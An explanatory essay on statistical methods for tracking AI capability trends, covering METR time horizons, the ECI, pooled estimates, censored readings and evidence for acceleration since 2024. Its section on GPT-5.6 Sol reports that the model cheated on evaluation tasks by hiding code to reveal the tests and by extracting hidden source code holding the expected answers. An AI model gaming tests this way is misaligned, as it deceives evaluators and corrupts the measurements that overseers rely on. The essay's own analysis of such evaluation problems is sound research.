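The post compares the four fits by leaving out one result at a time and checking how probable each fit makes that result. Their total scores differ by at most about 6 points across thousands of results. This test can hardly separate the trends, because each AI model has its own deviation vⱼ and many other task results, which let a fit predict the missing result well whatever the trend. Leaving out whole AI models would test the trend more directly, but there are only about 20 of them.

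The author also tried a trend that reaches infinity on a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the prior, so the data contain almost no information about it. The power law allowed the trend to accelerate or slow down, and the fitted curve accelerates.

Ge and colleagues reach a very different forecast from similar data. They fit an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading AI models and find that its steepest point, where such a curve reaches half its ceiling, was on 6 June 2025. GPT-5 was released two months later, and METR's January estimate of its horizon is 214 minutes, so a curve through that value would level off below about seven hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is already above that, even after the correction for noise in task lengths.

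A second version by Ge and colleagues is harder to rule out. It multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning, and the reasoning curve is steepest in June 2026. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential curve until about July 2026. Ge and colleagues present their work as a competing hypothesis, not a forecast.

The intervals in the table are probably too narrow even if the trend is right. One reason, given by the post's author, is that the fit treats the human times as exact. Another is that each AI model's deviation vⱼ does not carry over to the next release, so surprises never accumulate. In this respect, the joint model is closer to Farmer and Lafond's straight line with noise than to their random walk. If each year also brought a lasting surprise with a standard deviation of one doubling, the linear trend's interval for the 125-year milestone would widen from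 28 months to about 50.

### A typical task or a random task

The large spread in difficulty matters little for 50% horizons but a lot for 80% horizons. Suppose an AI model has a 50% horizon of 5 hours and a slope of 1. Half of all tasks are as hard as typical tasks 4.7 times as long, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks 1/4.7 as long.

On a task of average difficulty for its length, this AI model reaches 80% success at 75 minutes. But at that length it solves 95% of the easy tasks and only 46% of the hard ones, or about 70% overall. Its success rate on a random task is 80% at 38 minutes. Hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it, because success on the easy tasks is already close to 100%.

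*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on a typical task (the typical horizon) and 0.8 minutes on a random one (the marginal horizon). METR had reported about 15 minutes. The author concluded that METR's figures describe typical tasks and overstate 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten.

Thomas Kwa of METR objected in the comments that METR does not compute the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. For tasks recorded at about an hour, he said, it fits its curve to all the results, including those on hard tasks, so its 80% horizon is closer to the post's figure for a random task than for a typical one. For a model Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the post gave 80% horizons of about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR gave 42 minutes. Kwa expected a statistical model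 with accurate human times to put the random-task figure above METR's.

Barry agreed with Kwa, arguing that a curve that ignores differences between tasks of the same length still captures their effect, because they make it flatter. The author accepted that METR's figure isn't the typical horizon but doubted that it is the marginal one, since METR never averages over the spread in difficulty.

Barry had built his own Bayesian model, which also uses random tasks. Its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's, whereas the post's were far shorter. He thought the likely cause was the post's single σ, which counts errors in researchers' guesses about task length as real differences in difficulty. Barry kept tasks with guessed lengths separate and used only the timed ones to compute horizons. The author found this explanation plausible.

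The claim of a tenfold overstatement therefore looks weak. METR's SIMEX correction also went in the opposite direction, raising 80% horizons by roughly 20%. The choice of definition still affects forecasts. In the post's fits, defining horizons by random tasks instead of typical ones delays the one-month milestone at 80% success by 11 to 20 months, depending on the trend.

### Adding error in human times

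A joint model can also treat the true human time as unknown and each recorded time as a noisy measurement of it. Tomas Korenblit, the student who analysed METR's raw timings, added such a layer to the LessWrong model. This layer needs a distribution for how people's times vary on the same task. The post's author had suggested a Weibull distribution, which describes waiting times.

The data did not fit it. The heavy-tailed differences that he had found lean to the right on a logarithmic scale (skewness +1.09), while the logarithm of a Weibull variable always leans to the left. Korenblit compared three distributions by how well they predicted timings left out of the fit, where a higher score is better:

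| Distribution of human times | Score |
|---|---|
| Student t | −1,097.5 |
| Lognormal | −1,164.9 |
| Weibull | −1,219.3 |

With a Student t, one very slow person changes a task's estimated length much less. Korenblit also raised the assumed standard deviation of the errors in researchers' guesses from 0.8 to 1.25 in natural logarithms, and reports that the results changed little.

He then fitted a trend with a break, which the post's author had wanted to try but skipped because of the computing time. The break fell in early 2024, when capability growth rose from 0.41 to 3.14 units a year. A weighted mix of this trend and the straight line predicted best with 64% of the weight on the broken trend.

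That 64% is a weight for combining forecasts, not the probability of a break. Korenblit says the two trends fit almost equally well and calls the result a lean. Only two of the 20 AI models in METR's March analysis, both versions of GPT-4, came out before 2024, so the slope before the break rests on very little data unless he added older AI models. He published this informal analysis as a forum comment, with its code.

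### How a trend can hide a jump

Partial pooling, like the Kalman filter, cannot distinguish a lucky score from a breakthrough. Suppose AI models A and B both have measured time horizons of 16 hours when the trend predicts 2, and both results are real. With the same weights as before, the joint model estimates 6 hours 19 minutes for A and 3 hours 18 minutes for B. The estimates are this low because the prior assumes normal deviations with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, which makes a jump of three doublings almost impossible.

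A heavier-tailed prior corrects the estimate only when the measurement is precise. Suppose 1 release in 20 has an extra deviation, drawn with a standard deviation of 2 doublings. The probability that A had such a jump rises from 5% to 99%, and its estimated horizon becomes about 14 hours. For B the probability rises to only 42%, leaving a 58% chance that its horizon is around 3.3 hours and a 42% chance that it is around 11.5 hours.

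A lasting jump creates a second problem because the trend absorbs it. Suppose the same ten AI models have a true doubling time of 4.3 months, but the sixth brings a jump of two doublings that all later ones keep. An ordinary straight line fitted through the ten horizons then has a doubling time of 2.6 months. The fit turns a single jump into permanently faster growth, so a forecaster who extends the line will be further off every month.

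Replacing the fixed trend with the random walk from the ECI filter would let such a jump persist without changing the growth rate. The LessWrong post doesn't try this. Ge and colleagues come closest, with a flexible curve whose neighbouring segments are linked by a random walk. It fitted the horizons worse than their S-shaped curve, but they compared the two only on data already used for fitting. They also measured errors in the horizon instead of its logarithm, so the few longest horizons dominated the comparison.

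### Carrying the error into later regressions

Analysts often want to use capability estimates in further analysis, such as relating them to training compute or price, and they can repeat the same mistake there. Kearns makes this criticism of models based on scaling laws, which predict an AI model's performance from its size. His example is Ruan and colleagues (2024), who summarise the scores of 77 AI models on seven benchmarks with three numbers per model and treat those numbers as capabilities. These numbers account for 96.7% of the variation in the scores.

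Kearns contrasts two equations:

scores = weights × components

scores = loadings × capabilities + error

The first, which Ruan and colleagues use, has no error term, so luck or faulty marking in the seven benchmarks can end up in the capability estimates, which fit those benchmarks too closely. In Kearns's own model, size influences capability, and capability determines scores, apart from measurement error. This model predicted benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than the scaling-law method.

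Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from the leaderboard that Kearns used. They measured how stable the effect of model size is across benchmarks, contributors and model types. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of this effect was 0.53 for raw scores and 0.97 for an estimate of general ability that modelled error separately.

Pooled estimates can also mislead, because they are less spread out than the true capabilities. If every AI model were measured as imprecisely as B, and true deviations from the trend were normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the chance that an AI model lies more than 1.5 doublings above the trend would be 0.13%. Raw measurements would put that chance at 7%, and pooled estimates would put it at practically zero. An analyst who judges the risk of a jump from pooled estimates alone will conclude that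 progress is smoother than it is.

Educational testing solves this with plausible values. The analyst takes several random draws for each student from the range of abilities that fit the student's answers, instead of using one best estimate. The draws include the uncertainty that a single estimate leaves out, so they have the right spread. In the example, they would give the correct 0.13% if the model's assumptions hold.

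The analyst runs the later regression once for each set of draws and combines the results with Rubin's rules. The final estimate is the average of the estimates from each set. Its variance is the average variance within a set plus (1 + 1/L) times the variance between sets, where L is the number of sets. If 20 sets give average growth of 2.8 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.20 within each set and a standard deviation of 0.15 between sets, the combined standard error is √(0.0400 + 1.05 × 0.0225) = 0.25.

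Plausible values can bias a regression if they are drawn without using the other variable in it. Zhu drew 20 values for each of 782 AI models from their benchmark scores alone and used them to estimate how price rises with capability. The random part of each draw is unrelated to price, so it flattens the slope, just as error in task lengths flattened METR's curves. The typical slope from the draws was 0.61 times the slope from the point estimates. The log of quality-adjusted price fell by 0.51 a year with the draws and by 0.89 with the point estimates. Zhu reports both figures, along with the pooled one, and doesn't claim to know which is right.

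The same would happen to METR's trend if an analyst drew capabilities without using release dates. With 80% of the weight on the measurements and 20% on the overall average, the estimated doubling time would be 5.4 months when the true one is 4.3. The joint model avoids this because its draws depend on the date. A study of how horizons grow with training compute would also need compute in the model.

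## The reported acceleration since 2024 and two uncertain readings of 2026

Several analyses find that the frontier of AI capability began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. Random error in the scores is an unlikely explanation. A change in the tests is harder to rule out, and it could have affected the ECI and METR's time horizons at the same time. It is even less certain whether the pace changed again in 2026. METR could give only a lower bound on the time horizon of one leading model that year, and its estimate for another was 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

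### Which curve predicts best

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning problems that models solve by writing code. The simplest curve is a single straight line. Another has separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, and a third is a line that may break once. The other five can only bend upwards, and the most extreme reaches infinity on a finite date.

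A flexible curve can fit past data better than a straight line just by following the noise, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the first few models, predicted the results of models released in the following six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated this to the end of the record. On the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so the test supports an acceleration but does not determine its shape.

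On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for the benchmark's conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI adds that the index covers only about a year before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably.

The fits use unweighted least squares, which treats every score as exact. If the errors are independent, this probably doesn't create a false acceleration. Noise in the held-out scores adds about the same amount to every curve's average squared error, while noise in the scores used for fitting worsens the predictions of flexible curves most, so noise favours the straight line. The bias from keeping only record-setters probably isn't the cause either, because the result held when Epoch AI used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind,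 whether or not they set a record. But testing predictions against held-out scores can't expose an error that most newer models share, because the held-out scores contain it too.

Epoch AI estimates a trend of 14 index points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. These estimates account for more of the error because Epoch AI refitted both trends in each of the 500 bootstrap versions of the index, so an error that moves many models together widens the interval around each slope.

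The lower figure depends heavily on one model, however. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and scored 126.19. Claude 3 Opus, the next record-setter without reasoning, scored only 0.32 points more almost a year later. Straight lines through the published scores show what happens without GPT-4:

| Record-setting models | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, September 2024 to June 2026 | 14.2 |
| Others, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 |
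| Others without GPT-4, February 2024 to February 2025 | 10.8 |

Leaving out GPT-4 cuts the ratio between the two rates from 2.2 to 1.3. The slow year after GPT-4 may well have been real. If so, the speed-up began in early 2024, among models without reasoning. Reasoning models did add a one-off gain. When they appeared in September 2024, their fitted line was 4.7 points above the line for models without reasoning, which is about nine months of progress at the older pace.

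### How soon a doubling would show

Ho and colleagues simulated how quickly their version of the index would reveal a doubling of the pace. In a typical setting, 600 AI models appear over ten years, and each has scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Capability rises steadily until 2027, when the rate doubles. The detection method estimates each model's capability from the benchmark scores alone, fits a line with one break to the frontier models, and reports an acceleration if the slope after the break exceeds the slope before it by a set factor.

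At a moderate noise level, the method detected the doubling within two to three months when all models accelerated. Noise affected detection time most, and raising it eightfold, from half to four times the baseline, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The method detected a fourfold or eightfold acceleration barely faster than a doubling.

This speed comes with frequent false alarms. In simulated records with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. A forecaster who started with a 20% belief in an acceleration would then raise it to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, not to confirm them.

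False alarms may be even more common in real data, because the simulation draws its noise from a normal distribution. Three statistical tests rejected normality for the deviations in the real data, including the Jarque–Bera test, which measures skewness and kurtosis, while a fourth did not. The simulated noise is also independent from model to model, so the detection times don't account for errors that models share.

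A filter on the ECI frontier series would take somewhat longer to detect an acceleration. Suppose the pace doubled to 28 points a year after Claude Fable 5, new records came every 53 days, and half of the quoted error were independent. The second new record would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the old trend and the third about 3.2, so reasonable confidence would take three and a half to five months.

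Ho and colleagues' method dated the break in the real data to April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast and just under their threshold of 2. The date agrees with Korenblit's estimate from METR's data and is five months before the first reasoning models.

### A possible common cause

The agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons may not be independent confirmation of the acceleration, because the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Benchmark designers want tests that separate the current leaders, and many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. As an index includes more of these benchmarks, it gives more weight to the skills at which the newest models are strongest. Progress on the index can then speed up even if broader ability keeps improving at the old rate.

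METR's task suite could produce a similar break because it joins tasks that take seconds to tasks that take hours. If an AI model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate rises by 5 points on a one-step task, but from 12% to 36% on a task of 20 steps that must all succeed. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply in this way, steady improvement will look faster once the frontier reaches them. The frontier reached them at around the time of the reported break, since early versions of GPT-4 had horizons of about three and a half minutes.

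If both breaks had a common cause other than a real acceleration, their agreement would be much weaker evidence. Suppose a measure is three times as likely to show a break if the acceleration is real as if it is not. Breaks in two independent measures would then multiply the odds of a real acceleration by 9. But if a shift towards reasoning tests would have produced both breaks anyway, the second break adds almost no evidence, and the factor stays close to 3.

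The mix of tasks affects METR's trend. When METR moved to its current suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, although most of the AI models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. On both suites, horizons have still grown faster since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019.

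Defenders of the acceleration can reply that the ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so sharper benchmarks alone don't stretch the scale. The objection holds only if the benchmarks' curves differ in shape or the mix of skills changes.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their results depend on the choice of benchmarks by dropping a random selection of them 100 times. The estimated growth rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases. This supports the average rate more than the break, because random removal leaves the shift towards reasoning tests in place.

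Another check compared benchmarks on which leading developers report results with those on which they do not. AI models looked 0.12 units more capable on the first group, which is less than three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produce a difference at least that large. Developers therefore don't seem to have gained much by training for particular benchmarks, although this comparison does not separate reasoning tests from other tests.

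The timing is a better reply to the objection that the tests favour reasoning models, because such a bias can't easily explain why models without reasoning began to improve faster in early 2024. The timing also counts against Epoch AI's explanation, since reasoning models can't have caused a speed-up that began before they appeared.

Epoch AI cautions that the three measures showing an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models directly on the tasks. The evidence most likely reflects a real speed-up in those fields. It is unclear whether other abilities sped up as much, and WeirdML V2 gives reason to doubt the speed-up even within programming.

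### Jumps on a scale without equal intervals

METR estimated time horizons of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The increase in minutes was larger than all the progress that came before it, but it amounted to 1.2 doublings, compared with 6.5 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. We can't tell from the horizon data whether equal steps in capability correspond to equal increases in minutes or to equal numbers of doublings.

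Measuring progress in minutes rather than doublings also changes the excess kurtosis of the jumps. Suppose the horizon starts at one minute and doubles at each of ten releases. In doublings, all ten jumps are equal, so progress is perfectly smooth. In minutes, the jumps grow from 1 to 512, their excess kurtosis is 1.9, and the last one accounts for half of all progress.

The ECI has the same weakness, although its steps look equal. Its S-shaped formula treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 50% to 73%. Another curve could space the AI models differently and fit the scores almost as well. Ho and colleagues found that a version using a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted scores about as accurately as the S-curve.

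There is some evidence that the two scales agree. Ho and colleagues found a nearly straight-line relationship between estimated capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, which accounted for 85% of the variation. But METR and Ho and colleagues fit the same kind of S-shaped curve, so the agreement partly reflects a shared assumption.

Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by asking about a threshold, such as the chance that the next AI model will have a horizon above 40 hours. That probability is the same in minutes, in doublings or on any other scale that keeps the models in the same order. Kurtosis depends on the scale. The Kalman filter's results do too, because the filter assumes that errors and surprises are normal on the chosen scale.

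### A lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview

METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55. METR calls its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Statisticians call such a lower bound censored, because it shows only that the value lies beyond a limit.

Outside estimates of Mythos Preview's true time horizon varied widely. Before METR published its result, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, used the relationship between general benchmark scores and horizons to predict about 16 hours. That relationship was very close for 14 reasoning models, but Mythos Preview lay at or beyond the end of their range. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post, started from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and estimated 87 hours. METR's lower bound is compatible with both estimates.

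A state-space model can handle a lower bound by changing one step of the update. For an ordinary score, the filter weighs each possible capability by how probable it makes that exact score. For a lower bound, it uses the probability of a reading anywhere above the limit:

weight of x = predicted probability of x × Φ((x − L) / s)

Here x is the logarithm of the true horizon, L is the logarithm of the limit, s is the standard deviation of the measurement error, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below the value in brackets. Horizons far below 16 hours get almost no weight, and all horizons far above it keep their full weight.

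Mythos Preview came about two months after Opus 4.6, so a horizon that doubles every 4.3 months predicts roughly 16 hours. Suppose the standard deviation of that prediction is 0.8 doublings. METR's interval corresponds to a measurement error of about 0.7 doublings. The table shows what the reading does to the estimate:

| | Estimated horizon | Chance that the true horizon exceeds 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
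| Before the reading | 16 hours | 4.9% |
| Reading treated as exactly 16 hours | 16 hours | 0.6% |
| Reading treated as a lower bound | 22 hours | 9.7% |

The score matches the usual filter's prediction, so the filter's estimate narrows around 16 hours. Its probability of a horizon above 40 hours falls to about an eighth of the previous value, although the reading contains no evidence against such a horizon. The censored version instead doubles the previous probability.

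The lower bound shows only that the true horizon is above 16 hours, so any estimate of how far above depends on the distribution assumed for jumps. Under the normal prediction above, the chance of a horizon beyond 87 hours is 0.2%. The chance rises to 1.5% if 1 release in 20 brings an extra jump with a standard deviation of 2 doublings.

Treating lower bounds as exact values also distorts the size and timing of jumps. Suppose four successive models have true horizons of 16, 32, 64 and 128 hours. A suite that stops at 16 hours gives the first three the same reading, and a longer suite then measures the fourth correctly. The record shows two releases without progress and then a jump of three doublings, although each model doubled the previous one's horizon. METR has begun to add longer tasks, so this could happen to its series unless METR or its readers mark the earlier values as lower bounds.

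One strong result is weak evidence that the pace of progress has changed. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the British government, likewise judged it too early to call a new trend from its cyber results.

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

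Marking such runs as failures, as METR normally does, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because no data remained for several informative long tasks.

The three figures differ in what they assume about runs that the model never completed honestly:

success rate = (honest successes + c × cheating runs) / all runs

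The unknown c is the share of cheating runs that would have succeeded without cheating. METR's usual rule counts cheating runs as failures, which sets c to 0. Counting them as successes sets c to 1, and discarding them assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the honest runs did. Suppose an AI model attempts a task six times, with two honest successes, one honest failure and three cheating runs. Its success rate is 33% under the usual rule, 83% if cheating counts as success and 67% if METR discards the cheating runs.

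Discarding cheating runs probably overstates the horizon if models cheat most on tasks they can't solve, because most of those runs would have failed. The usual rule of counting them as failures probably understates it, because some would have succeeded without cheating. The true horizon should therefore lie between the two extreme readings, apart from sampling error.

A statistical model with a single normal error uses the 11.3-hour estimate and its interval as given. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. But on the ECI, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.06 and Opus 4.6 scored 154.98, a gap of about five months of progress, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. A trend fitted to the 11.3 hours would show a slowdown that depends on a scoring rule.

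A better approach is to run the filter separately for each rule. GPT-5.6 Sol came nearly five months after Opus 4.6, so the 4.3-month doubling time predicts about 25 hours. Suppose the standard deviation of that prediction is 1 doubling. The calculation treats "over 270 hours" as a lower bound and gives it the same error as the 71-hour reading. The figures are rough, because METR's intervals are lopsided:

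| Treatment of cheating runs | METR's reading | Filtered estimate | Chance that the true horizon exceeds 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reading yet | none | 25 hours | 25% |
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 15 hours | 1% |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 29 hours | 31% |
| Successes | over 270 hours | 39 hours | 49% |

The filtered estimates differ much less than the readings because the two long readings are so imprecise that the filter gives them little weight. If the three rules are treated as equally likely, the chance of a horizon above 40 hours is 27%, compared with 25% before the test. Using only the standard figure would cut it to 1%. Averaging the three readings on a logarithmic scale would give 60 hours, which none of the rules supports.

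METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from benchmark scores OpenAI shared, and from the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far beyond other leading models. This is a reasonable way to judge the model's risks, but because the conclusion relies on the trend, it can't be evidence about whether the trend has changed.

More runs on the same tasks would reduce the sampling error but not the gap between the rules. Evaluators could estimate c directly by closing the loopholes and repeating the affected tasks. c may differ between models, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats. If OpenAI trains later models in the same way, the problem may persist across releases and be mistaken for a real change in capability.

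AI models without a published horizon can also distort the trend. METR publishes an estimate only once it is confident in it, and its list of recent models without one included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR cites limited staff time as one reason for such gaps, and gaps with that cause distort the trend little. But if the strongest models are missing because the task suite can't measure them, a trend fitted to the remaining models will be too flat. An analyst who knows a model is missing for that reason can include a lower bound on its horizon.
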